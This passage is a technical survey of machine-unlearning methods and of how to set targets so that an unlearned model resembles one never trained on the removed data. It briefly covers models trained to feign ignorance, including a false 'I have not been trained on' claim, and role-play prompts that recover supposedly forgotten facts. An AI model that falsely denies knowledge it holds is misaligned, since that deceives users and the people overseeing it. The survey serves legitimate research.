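A looser version of the subtraction step exists for language models. Ren and colleagues describe how a developer can train an assistant model on the forget set and subtract its logits from the original model's. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) proposes a method of this type. But the assistant's logits reflect what it learned from the forget set, not how the original model would have turned out without training on that set, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to match the reference value.

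### Using an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint from before the forget set arrived can't replace the model, but it can supply the targets for the forget set alone.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested this idea on nine small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each base model two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep. They made a reference model by repeating the training without the facts to forget. Their method, *KL reversion*, trains the model taught both sets to match the base model on the facts to forget and to stay as it was on the facts to keep.

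On the phrasings used in training, the KL divergence from the reference model was about 2–4 for KL reversion and a related method that subtracts weights. It was about 5–7 for gradient ascent and NPO, even after Yang and Yeung tried 32 combinations of settings. On TOFU, the divergence was about 0.1 for KL reversion and 0.7–1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO.

These scores made the models look better than they were. When Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts in ways that no training or unlearning step had used, many models that had scored well turned out to have retained them. Models rated adequate on the trained phrasings had an average loss on the rephrased facts 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. A statistical test for leftover knowledge rejected 77–87% of the models produced by KL reversion,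 gradient ascent and NPO.

Any method that matches outputs can miss some of the questions that involve a fact, because there can be hundreds of them. A developer who supplies targets for "Where was Delfina Marroz born?" has not necessarily changed the answer to "Which city was Marroz's first home?" Image classifiers don't have this problem in the same way, since the thing to forget is usually a particular image.

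Copying one reference model exactly also has limited value, because retrained models differ from one another. When Yang and Yeung repeated the training of their reference models, a tenth of the facts typically shifted by more than 0.93 nats, or a factor of 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest model family, the figure was 2.92.

KL reversion assumes that nothing learned after the checkpoint would change the right answer on the forget set. Suppose the model was trained on a lot of text about Portuguese surnames after the checkpoint, so the reference model outputs "Lisbon" for Marroz 20% of the time, while the checkpoint might do so only 5% of the time. KL reversion would then make "Lisbon" less likely than it is under the reference model.

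### Using examples the model has never seen

When no suitable checkpoint exists, the developer can look at how the model treats similar material that was not in its training data. If unlearning succeeds, the model should presumably treat the forget set the same way.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, developed this idea for image classifiers. Their method, ReGUn, needs a held-out set of labelled images that the model never trained on. For each batch of forget-set images, it picks a held-out batch $B_h$ with the same number of images from each class, runs the unchanged original model on it, and averages the predictions:

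$$q = \frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{x' \in B_h} p_0(\cdot \mid x').$$

It then trains the model to give predictions close to $q$ on every forget-set image in the batch and, with a second loss, to predict the correct labels of retained images.

The original model was trained on the forget set but not on the held-out images, so its predictions on the held-out images are a reasonable substitute for a retrained model's. Mirlach and colleagues checked this by computing $q$ with a retrained model instead. The results were about the same when the forget set was random. The two models' predictions differed on individual held-out images, but averaging removed about 90% or more of the difference.

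Averaging creates a different problem, because every image in the batch gets the same target. If a batch contains equal numbers of images from ten classes, an accurate classifier's predictions average about 10% per class. ReGUn therefore pulls the model towards giving "cat" a 10% probability on a clear photograph of a cat, where a retrained model would usually be confident and correct. The retain loss pulls the other way, so the result depends partly on the balance between the two. The table shows the results when the forget set was a random 10% of the available images. A membership inference score of 50% is chance.

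| | Original | Retrained | ReGUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on forget set | 100% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on test set | 94.3% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, membership inference | 59.5% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on forget set | 100% | 59.5% | 63.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on test set | 61.0% | 59.3% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, membership inference | 86.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% |

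The membership attack could no longer pick out the forget set, but the models were less accurate on new images than retrained models, by about three points on CIFAR-10 and nearly seven on Tiny-ImageNet (a harder collection with 200 classes). Anyone who measured accuracy could notice this. ReGUn still ranked first or second among ten methods in all six main comparisons, which combined accuracy and membership inference. When only 1% of Tiny-ImageNet had to be forgotten, ReGUn lowered accuracy on the forget set too far, to 52.9%, compared with 61.5% for a retrained model.

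ReGUn gives clearly wrong targets when the forget set is a whole class. For example, the original model still recognises cats in held-out photographs, whereas a model that never saw a cat would call them dogs or something else. Mirlach and colleagues found that averaging doesn't remove this difference and that a retrained model gives better targets in this case. ReGUn also needs held-out images that resemble the training data, though a small number often sufficed. Mirlach and colleagues did not test it on language models or other generative models.

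*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also for image classifiers, adjusts unlearning for each image. For each class, it fits a bell curve to the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer on unseen images. It then compares the model's probability for each forget-set image with the curve for that class, and uses the result to set how strongly the model unlearns the image. This helps when a deletion request is lopsided, as when a shopper's history consists mostly of two or three kinds of product. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that existing methods made models forget some images too much and others too little in such cases, with the largest errors in the classes that had the fewest images to forget.

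FaLW assumes that a forget-set image is typical of its class, but a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" is not. A model might assign "chair" a 90% probability for unseen photographs of real chairs, so it would appear to have forgotten enough if it also assigned "chair" a 90% probability for the cat. A model retrained without the photograph would almost never label the cat "chair". Class averages are therefore least reliable for highly memorized examples, which most need unlearning.

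### Unseen text as a target for language models

*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) sets targets for language models in a similar way. The method measures the model's average loss per token on unseen texts that resemble the forget set in features such as length and subject, and uses the results to define a target band. If a passage's loss is below the band, training raises it, as gradient ascent would. This effect fades inside the band, and above the band training lowers the loss. For a band from 1.4 to 2.2, a memorized answer's loss of 0.4 would rise towards 1.4 and then largely stop.

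Yao tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the news articles in MUSE. Pulling losses back down when they rose above the band reduced overshooting. At one checkpoint, 30% of the forget-set passages were above the band, compared with 47% without this correction. But the model still did not treat the forget set like unseen text. The band ran from the 50th to the 90th percentile of the unseen texts' losses, so about 40% of unseen passages should fall inside it, but only 13% of the forget-set passages did. The privacy leakage score, whose target is zero, moved only from −0.998 to −0.965.

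The average loss on the forget set rose from 0.58 to 1.56, but on the retain set it rose almost as much, from 0.76 to 1.67. The model therefore seems to have moved towards the target mostly by getting worse at news articles in general, which leaves the forget set nearly as easy to tell apart from other text as before. These results come from a single random seed. Yao also warns that comparison texts of the wrong kind define the wrong target, even if there are many of them.

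Finding texts of the right kind can be impossible even in principle. Suppose the retain set in one case contains nothing about the Marroz family, and in another includes a family history stating that every Marroz was born in Lisbon. In both cases, the original model, which was trained on the biography, might answer "Lisbon" 90% of the time and give the same answers about unseen novelists. But a model trained without the biography would answer "Lisbon" 20% of the time in the first case and perhaps 80% in the second. The original model's behaviour on unseen novelists therefore can't determine which target is right.

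Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this. They consider a developer who must choose among several unlearned models without a reference model, using the models' losses on the forget set, a measure of side effects, and the original model's losses on unseen facts. Under some assumptions about these quantities, a rule that always chooses well exists if and only if the quantities determine how well the reference model would predict the forget set. The losses on unseen facts can show this when the forget set contains arbitrary made-up facts, which nobody could infer from anything else, but not when it contains facts that the retained data imply.

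Unseen questions and answers are a poor target for unlearning on TOFU. The answers about its fictitious authors follow a recognisable style, so a model retrained without some of the authors still predicts their answers fairly well, with a loss of about 0.5–2. On the unseen questions and answers that Yang and Yeung chose for comparison, the loss was about 8. A developer who aimed for that loss would make the model predict the forgotten answers far worse than the retrained model does. All 16 unlearned models in each run failed a test based on these questions, because no achievable amount of forgetting was enough to pass it.

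Yang and Yeung also found a way to detect this problem without retraining. They put the supporting evidence from the retained data into the base model's prompt and measured how well the model could then predict the fact. If it does nearly as well as the original model, the fact can be inferred from the retained data, and the reference model will probably predict it well too. In a controlled experiment, this estimate ranked cases almost perfectly, but its average error was 1.7 nats, or a factor of more than five in probability. A developer can use it to identify when unseen facts are a poor guide to the target, but it is too imprecise to serve as the target.

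### Using another model's guesses

Another option is for a different language model to guess what the reference model would say. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, gave GPT-4o sample questions with their true answers and the answers of a reference model that had never learned the facts. GPT-4o then predicted the reference model's answers to further questions. When asked the genre of a fictitious author of French literature, the reference model answered "Alternate History". GPT-4o guessed "Science Fiction", which is a different answer but also a wrong genre.

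Their method, EGUP, uses these guesses as a limit on forgetting. During unlearning it compares the model's loss on the true answer with its loss on the guess, and adds a penalty once the true answer becomes the more surprising of the two. (This follows the explanation in the text; the printed algorithm has the inequality the other way round.)

On TOFU, with ten authors to remove, adding EGUP to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 for Phi-1.5 and from less than 0.0001 to 0.96 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality stayed below 0.0001 when EGUP was added to NPO alone or to gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss. EGUP also weights examples by their similarity to the retained data, so the guesses may not account for the whole improvement.

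The limit is only roughly in the right place. A model that never learned the facts would normally give its own guess a higher probability than the true answer, so a penalty that starts when the two are equal can stop the unlearning too early. If the reference model would output "Porto" 30% of the time and the true answer, "Lisbon", 20%, unlearning should end with "Lisbon" less likely than "Porto".

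EGUP is also partly circular, because GPT-4o needs sample answers from a model that never learned the facts. These are easy to get for TOFU, since the base model was never trained on the invented authors. For a book that was in the data from the start of training, the developer has no earlier version of the model to sample. Samples from another company's model would show how that model guesses, and it may also have been trained on the book.

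## Training a model to be fluently ignorant

A developer who can't get usable targets from a reference model can choose how an ignorant model should reply and train the model to reply that way. Asked where Delfina Marroz was born, a model that was never trained on her biography might say that it doesn't know, name the same wrong city every time, or name a different city each time. These replies all show *fluent ignorance*, meaning that they are coherent but come from a model without the knowledge. But an unlearned model can pass as never-trained only if it gives the kind of reply that its own reference model would give.

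What a model says about a person it never learned about depends on the type of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and "Delfina Marroz was born in" nearly always continues with a place, so it guesses one. A chat model, which is further trained to answer questions, may reply that it has no information about her. The content of the further training also matters. TOFU's reference models are trained on thousands of confident answers about invented authors, so they guess even about an author absent from their training data.

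### Generic replacements

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Who's Harry Potter?*, where they tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For every token in the books, they combined two methods to estimate what a model never trained on them would have predicted, which they called the *generic prediction*.

One way starts by training the model further on the books. This *reinforced model* knows them even better, and the tokens whose logits have risen are probably specific to the books. If $v_{\text{base}}$ and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ are the logits before and after this training, the generic prediction is

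$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Suppose further training on the Marroz biography raises the logit of "Lisbon" from 6 to 8 and leaves "Porto" at 3. With $\alpha = 2$ the generic logit of "Lisbon" is 2, so the model learns to prefer "Porto". With $\alpha = 1$ it is 4 and "Lisbon" still wins. The formula can't tell the developer which $\alpha$ would give "Lisbon" the 20% that the reference model gives it.

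It also fails when the original model is already almost certain, because further training then hardly changes the logits and leaves little to subtract. Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, which GPT-4 listed along with ordinary replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the text with the replacements in place and used its predictions as training targets for the unchanged text. In the Marroz case, the developer would replace her name with that of an unknown, such as Teresa Valadim, and record the model's predictions of Valadim's birthplace. The developer would then train the model to make the same predictions for Marroz. These are quite close to the reference model's predictions, since Marroz is an unfamiliar Portuguese name to that model too.

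Swapping names causes its own errors. After naive training, the model would have a character called Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated mentions of a name out of the loss.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training. Before fine-tuning, the most likely next word after "Harry Potter studies" was "magic", at 22%. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" had fallen to zero to four decimal places, and that of "the" had risen from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

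Later tests showed that the unlearned model had kept much of its knowledge of the books. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 58.6% on multiple-choice questions about them, compared with 66.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Although it wrote as if it had never read the books, it could still recognise many of the right answers.

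By contrast, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) shows replies from a Llama 2 chat model that merely acts as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The replies include stage directions such as "blinks innocently" and nervous giggles, and one addresses the user as Hermione. The paper lists these as examples of correct unlearning. They don't contain the answers, but readers would recognize that the ignorance is feigned.

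### What a novice would write

Gandikota and colleagues let the model judge which text shows knowledge. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares the model's predictions after two different introductions. One, $c_-$, presents the text as the work of an expert on the subject, and the other, $c_+$, as the work of a novice. The target for the next token $x_t$, given the preceding text $x_{<t}$, is

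$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The change raises the probability of tokens that a novice would be more likely than an expert to write, and lowers the probability of the others. The number $\eta$ sets how strong the change is.

Suppose the model answers "Lisbon" 90% of the time with no introduction, 95% of the time as an expert on Marroz and 60% of the time as a novice. With $\eta = 1$ the target for "Lisbon" is 42%, and with $\eta = 2$ it is 5%. Matching the reference model's 20% requires an $\eta$ of about 1.4, which the developer could find only by already knowing the 20% figure. The method also relies on the model's ability to imitate someone who doesn't know a fact that the model knows. The model does this badly here, since it answers "Lisbon" three times as often as the reference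 model even when imitating a novice.

A separate loss keeps the text fluent. The developer samples continuations from the reweighted distribution and trains the model to keep matching that distribution as it reads its own output. Without this loss, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, forgot just as much but wrote gibberish on the erased subjects. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without it. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling expert text from novice text.

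On the WMDP questions about hazardous biology, ELM lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7%, about the same as RMU's 30.5%. ELM's replies were easier to read than RMU's. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model. ELM's activations were unusual in the early layers but returned to a normal size by the middle layers, whereas RMU's stayed abnormal throughout.

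Low perplexity is weak evidence of fluency, though, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 8.60 for the original model and 1.33 after gradient ascent with a retain loss, yet GPT-4o rated the unlearned model's fluency at 1.01 out of 5.

Fluent replies can also contain clues that a model once learned the content. Gandikota and colleagues print ELM's reply to a technical question about two families of viruses. The reply includes a vague guess that "alphaviruses are alpha dominant", a comment that vaccine development is crucial, and a remark that the idea sounds too dangerous to pursue. A model never trained on text about these viruses might well produce the same bad guess, but there would be less reason to expect the remark about danger.

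### Plausible alternatives

A more direct approach is to write the wrong answers in advance. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, prompted the original model to rewrite each answer in the forget set with different facts. For Marroz's birthplace it might produce "Porto", "Coimbra" and "Braga". Their method, AltPO, then minimises

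$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

along with a retain loss. Here $y$ is the true answer, $y_a$ is an alternative, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the alternative becomes more probable or the true answer less so. Unlike NPO, it tells the model what to say instead.

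Mekala and colleagues sample several alternative answers to each question because a model trained on only one would repeat it confidently. If every alternative is "Porto", the model learns a new false fact about Marroz. Training it on several different cities leaves it unsure, as a model that never learned the answer should be.

They also explain that training on "I don't know" worked badly on TOFU because giving the same stock phrase for every question is far from how the model would normally answer, so learning it takes larger changes to the weights. The table shows results for a Llama 2 model that had to forget 20 authors. The coherence test uses a classifier to score how much each reply resembles gibberish, then compares the scores with those of the retrained model. Its p-value should be high, as with forget quality. The last column gives the proportion of replies that GPT-4o mini judged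 sensible and consistent with the question.

| | Forget quality | Coherence test, p-value | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 20% |
| Trained on "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.0 | 65% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 86% |

NPO's forget quality is nearly as good as AltPO's, but the model produces gibberish, which reveals that it has unlearned something. AltPO's text is as clean as the retrained model's by the classifier's measure, but about one in seven of its replies doesn't make sense as an answer to the question, while the retrained model had no such failures.

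AltPO has no correct end point either. Its loss keeps falling as the true answer becomes less likely, and the alternatives are chosen to differ from the truth, so the model never practises guessing "Lisbon". If asked a hundred times, the unlearned model might name every large city in Portugal except Lisbon, which the reference model would name about twenty times.

High scores also don't show that the knowledge is gone. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested AltPO and three other fine-tuning methods on TOFU. Several scored very well on forget quality, but adversarial prompts, such as role-play and sentence completion, could still recover much of the supposedly forgotten information.

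ReLearn, a method by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, trains a model on answers that are relevant but deliberately vague. When asked how fans can contact a fictitious person whose email address it must forget, the model should reply that fans can use conventional electronic channels. Another language model writes these answers, along with variants of each question, and checks that they reveal nothing sensitive. The developer then fine-tunes the model with the ordinary loss, which makes these answers more likely. This loss stops falling when the model's distribution matches that of the training answers, whereas gradient ascent can keep increasing its loss without limit.

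The table compares ReLearn with NPO, which had its own retain loss, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The forgetting rate is the share of replies that omit or contradict the key facts. GPT-4o scored fluency and relevance on the forget set from 1 to 5.

| | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy questions, NPO | 99% | 45% | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Privacy questions, ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.94 | 4.10 |
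| TOFU, NPO | 100% | 54% | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| TOFU, ReLearn | 81% | 98% | 4.76 | 3.55 |

ReLearn's replies are clearly better to read, but they may not be what an ignorant model would write. When asked where Marroz was born, a ReLearn model might answer that she comes from a city in her home country. People talk like this when they know something and have promised not to tell. A model that is guessing normally names a city. If the ReLearn model answered plainly about other novelists and vaguely about this one, the vagueness would be a trace of the unlearning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues score forgetting against the true answers and don't report how a retrained model would reply, so their results can't show whether a ReLearn model replies like one that never learned the content.

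### Ignorance as a spread of probabilities

An observer who can read token probabilities can measure how unsure a model is by its *entropy*,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. For $n$ equally likely tokens it is $\log n$.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) measures what happens when a model doesn't know a fact. It compares 50 questions and answers about made-up facts, written by GPT-5.5, with 50 about real facts that the tested model had memorised. It looks only at the tokens that carry the fact, such as "Lisbon" in "Marroz was born in Lisbon".

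| Average at the answer token | Memorised facts | Fictitious facts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 3.96 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 68% | 25% |
| Total for the five likeliest tokens | 89% | 51% |

An entropy of 3.96 is what a model would have if it were choosing evenly among about 52 tokens. So ignorance does look like higher entropy. Some researchers go further and treat it as maximum entropy. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) describes a uniform distribution as total uncertainty and argues that unlearning should push predictions towards it. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as here, the maximum is 11.76. Entropy on the fictitious facts was far below that. Even with no knowledge of the subject, the model gave its top guess a 25% chance, over 30,000 times what a uniform distribution would give it.

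A question contains information even for someone who has never heard of its subject. If it asks where a person was born, the answer is a place, and a Portuguese name suggests a place in Portugal. Suppose the reference model outputs "Porto" 30% of the time, "Lisbon" 20%, and each of 25 other places 2%. (We treat each place as a single token.) The table compares the reference model with models that have learned other kinds of reply.

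| Behaviour | "Lisbon" | "Porto" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 1% | 0.56 |
| Reference model | 20% | 30% | 2.64 |
| One wrong city, learned as a fact | 1% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Four wrong cities, equally often | 0% | 25% | 1.39 |
| Every token equally likely | 0.0008% | 0.0008% | 11.76 |

Training towards the last row would overshoot in much the same way as gradient ascent, and a model that reached it would produce random tokens. In practice researchers hold the method back. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* flattens only the leading candidates. *BLADE* (2026) stops pushing on a token once its entropy reaches a set fraction $\tau$ of the maximum:

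$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \tau H_{\max} - H(p_t)\right).$$

The measurements on fictitious facts suggest a $\tau$ of about 0.34, since 3.96 is about 34% of 11.76. But the sum covers every token of the forget text, and no single threshold suits them all. In "Marroz was born in Lisbon", any fluent model gives "in" a probability near 1 after "born", whether or not it was trained on facts about her, so "in" and "Lisbon" need different thresholds. The right threshold also varies between facts, because the reference model gives a probability of 85% to Marroz having written in Portuguese and a much lower probability to any birthplace.

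The method of Xu, Qu and colleagues, KARU, acts mainly on the tokens that carry a fact, which made up under 10% of the replies on one benchmark. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and receives a reward for each token. They derive the ideal reward for token $v$ from the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model:

$$r_v = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_R(v)}.$$

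For "Lisbon" this is −1.5 when the probability is 90%, zero at the reference value of 20%, and +1.4 when the probability has fallen to 5%. The change of sign automatically corrects overshooting. Xu, Qu and colleagues have no reference model, so they keep only the sign they expect, which is −1 for every token that carries the forgotten knowledge and +1 for every token of a refusal. "Lisbon" therefore still gets −1 at 5%, and overshooting is no longer corrected.

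KARU also raises entropy at the fact-carrying tokens, and it saves time by computing that entropy over only the 50 or 100 most likely candidates. Fifty equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3.9, which is close to the average for fictitious facts. The distribution would still have the wrong shape, because the top candidate would have a 2% chance instead of 25%.

On questions about real people, KARU reduced the overlap between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's replies and the correct answers from 76.9 to about 23 on a 100-point scale. RULE, the earlier reinforcement learning method it builds on, reduced it to between 30 and 33. Human raters gave KARU's sample replies full marks for natural refusal. One of these replies was "I have not been trained on information about Confucius." Training data drawn from a large part of the web certainly includes text about Confucius, so the reply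 is false, and it also reveals that somebody has tampered with the model.

### Removing a fact or hiding it

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use entropy to distinguish removing a fact from obfuscating it, since the two can look alike in a model's replies. They count a fact as removed when the model is as uncertain about it as a model trained without it. Obfuscation adds wrong answers but leaves the right one in the model. Probability moves to a few of these distractors, so the entropy stays too low, and the original fact may come back when a question rules them out.

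They tested this on ten people from Wikipedia, unlearning two at a time. Their example of obfuscation was WHP+, a successor to the Harry Potter method. It trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. When asked where the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born, the model answered New York City. It also answered yes to every yes-or-no question about the targets, whether the suggested answer was true or false. Asking both "Was Marroz born in Lisbon?" and "Was Marroz born in Oslo?" would expose such a model.

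Their own method, DF-MCQ, turns what the model knows about a person into several hundred multiple-choice questions and trains it to consider all the options equally likely. With choices $c$ for question $X_i$ and a uniform distribution $u$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_i) \,\|\, u(c)\big).$$

A second term keeps the model's answers about other people unchanged. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The multiple-choice questions had five options, so chance accuracy is 20% and the largest possible entropy is 1.61.

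| | Refuses open questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | Entropy over the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9% | 37% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 93% | 19% | 1.61 |

WHP+ also gave an average probability of 29% to the option that had appeared in its training passages, so an observer could work out which false answers the developer had used. DF-MCQ showed no such preference.

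A model trained only on multiple-choice letters began to say "I couldn't find any information on Benedetto Varchi." Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the 93% partly reflects this tuning.

DF-MCQ reaches the maximum entropy, which Sun and colleagues' definition does not require. The definition compares the unlearned model with one trained without the fact, and they had no such model to measure. Suppose the options for Marroz's birthplace are Lisbon, Osaka, Oslo, Toronto and Nairobi. A model trained without facts about her would choose Lisbon most of the time because of her name, and one that gave each city exactly 20% would look as if it had been tampered with. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that names hint at nationality. When they made the DF-MCQ model answer yes or no, it answered yes to 78% of the true suggestions and to 58–75% of the false ones,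 depending on the set. The difference could come from leftover knowledge or sensible guessing, and only a model trained without the fact could show which.

They also admit that removal and obfuscation have no clear boundary. With enough different wrong answers, obfuscation would spread probability across answers as widely as removal does.

### Refusals in the model's own words

When a chat model refuses a question, it should use its own usual wording. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that wording by asking each model about things it could not have learned, such as the currency of Thalvoria, a made-up country. Llama replied that it was unable to verify the information, Mistral's small model Ministral that it couldn't assist, and Qwen that it couldn't answer the question. The paper's method, JensUn++, trains each model to give its own phrase whenever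 someone asks about the removed facts.

The loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

In JensUn++, $P$ is the model's prediction and $Q$ puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so no token can dominate the training, and it is zero once the model is certain to refuse. In about half of the training examples, the model sees the beginning of the true answer and has to break off and refuse. When Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to unlearn the Challenger disaster without these partial answers, at least one version of a question could still get it to reveal the answer for 48% of the facts, compared with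 none when the partial answers were included.

They then removed four topics in turn from the same model and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version of a question revealed it.

| | Facts still revealed | Gibberish replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.4% |
| NPO | 29% | 25% |
| JensUn (the earlier version) | 14% | 77% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% |

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduced JensUn, which also trains the model to refuse. But the model often began with "No idea" and then continued with unrelated text.

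JensUn++ trains a model to reply almost as an ignorant chat model would, with its natural refusal, but Peleg and colleagues put the word "Unfortunately," in front because the refusal alone made forgetting less reliable. On the Challenger topic, 8% of the facts (two out of 25) survived training with the plain refusal, and none survived with the added word. After further training on retained questions, those figures rose to 48% and 16%. The added word makes unlearning more durable, but it also marks the forgotten topic, unless the model has started to use it for invented countries too. Stopping mid-answer could also mark the topic. If somebody starts the reply with "Marroz was born in", an ignorant model would probably guess the rest, whereas JensUn++ has trained the model to stop and apologise.

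### Refusing or guessing

A refusal resembles ignorance only if the model would also refuse questions about comparable subjects that it really doesn't know. Otherwise the refusal reveals which topic was removed, as in Au and colleagues' example of the medical assistant that declined to discuss one patient's HIV treatment. No wording would hide the removal of someone as famous as Confucius, because every other model of the same kind can answer questions about him. Au and colleagues advise against stereotyped refusals, but they warn that refusing more broadly makes the model less useful and may just create a larger boundary for an observer to find. They propose that nobody should be able to tell from the outputs which questions fall inside the forgotten region.

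Guessing avoids that boundary but can do more harm. An invented birthplace for a fictional novelist is harmless, whereas a confident falsehood about a living person may be defamatory. Peleg and colleagues asked unlearned models about a famous singer's public crisis, and some of the replies contained invented scandals, including allegations of abuse. They consider such output unacceptable both ethically and legally, which is why they chose refusal. Mekala and colleagues suggest detecting answers that the model is unsure of and filtering them out, though users would then presumably get a refusal or nothing at all. (Whether a model should pretend not to know something is a further question.)

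If resemblance is the only goal, training does not always have to choose between refusing and guessing, because a chat model may do both. Suppose the reference version of a chat model says it has no information about Marroz in 60% of its replies and names a city in the other 40%. If a fifth of those guesses are "Lisbon", its overall chance of saying "Lisbon" is 8%. A model trained always to refuse and a model trained always to guess would both fail to match the reference model. An observer would need few questions to notice, because the reference model would refuse ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time and guess ten times in a row about 0.01% of the time.

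A developer could estimate these proportions by asking the original chat model about made-up Portuguese novelists, then train it to answer questions about Marroz with the same mixture of refusals and guesses, in the same wording. None of the methods above does quite this. AltPO trains the model only to guess, and JensUn++ trains it to give only a single refusal. The mixture would still be wrong wherever the retained data contain clues to the answer, such as the family history that places every Marroz in Lisbon, because the data contain no such clues about made-up novelists.

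## Keeping behaviour on unrelated prompts unchanged

An unlearned model could answer every question about Delfina Marroz exactly as its reference model would and still be recognisable as unlearned. Nearly everything an observer might ask is unrelated to her, and the weights that store her birthplace also help to produce recipes, computer code and answers about volcanoes. If unlearning changes these unrelated outputs in a distinctive way, an observer can tell that the developer removed something without guessing what it was. Chen and colleagues did this with general-knowledge questions.

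### Ways to hold behaviour fixed

Developers usually add a retain loss to the forgetting loss. The simplest is cross-entropy, the loss of ordinary training, on a sample of retained text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

An alternative penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

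Suppose a retained recipe says "Add two eggs", and after "Add two" the original model gives "eggs" a probability of 40% and "cups" 30%. Cross-entropy immediately pushes the logit of "eggs" up with a strength of 0.6 and that of "cups" down with a strength of 0.3, even if unlearning has changed neither probability. The KL loss doesn't push either logit until the model's probabilities differ from the original ones.

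Over billions of words, the cross-entropy pushes would roughly cancel, because different recipes call for different amounts. But when a retain set of a few hundred examples is repeated many times, the model learns those examples. Peleg and colleagues used NPO to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster, with cross-entropy on questions about related topics, such as other space missions. Its accuracy on the retained questions rose from 28% to 77%, while its accuracy on new questions about the same topics fell from 36% to 21%. Removing text about the disaster should not make a reference model better at answering those particular retained questions. With three methods that match the original model's outputs or activations instead, accuracy on the retained questions stayed between 24% and 27%.

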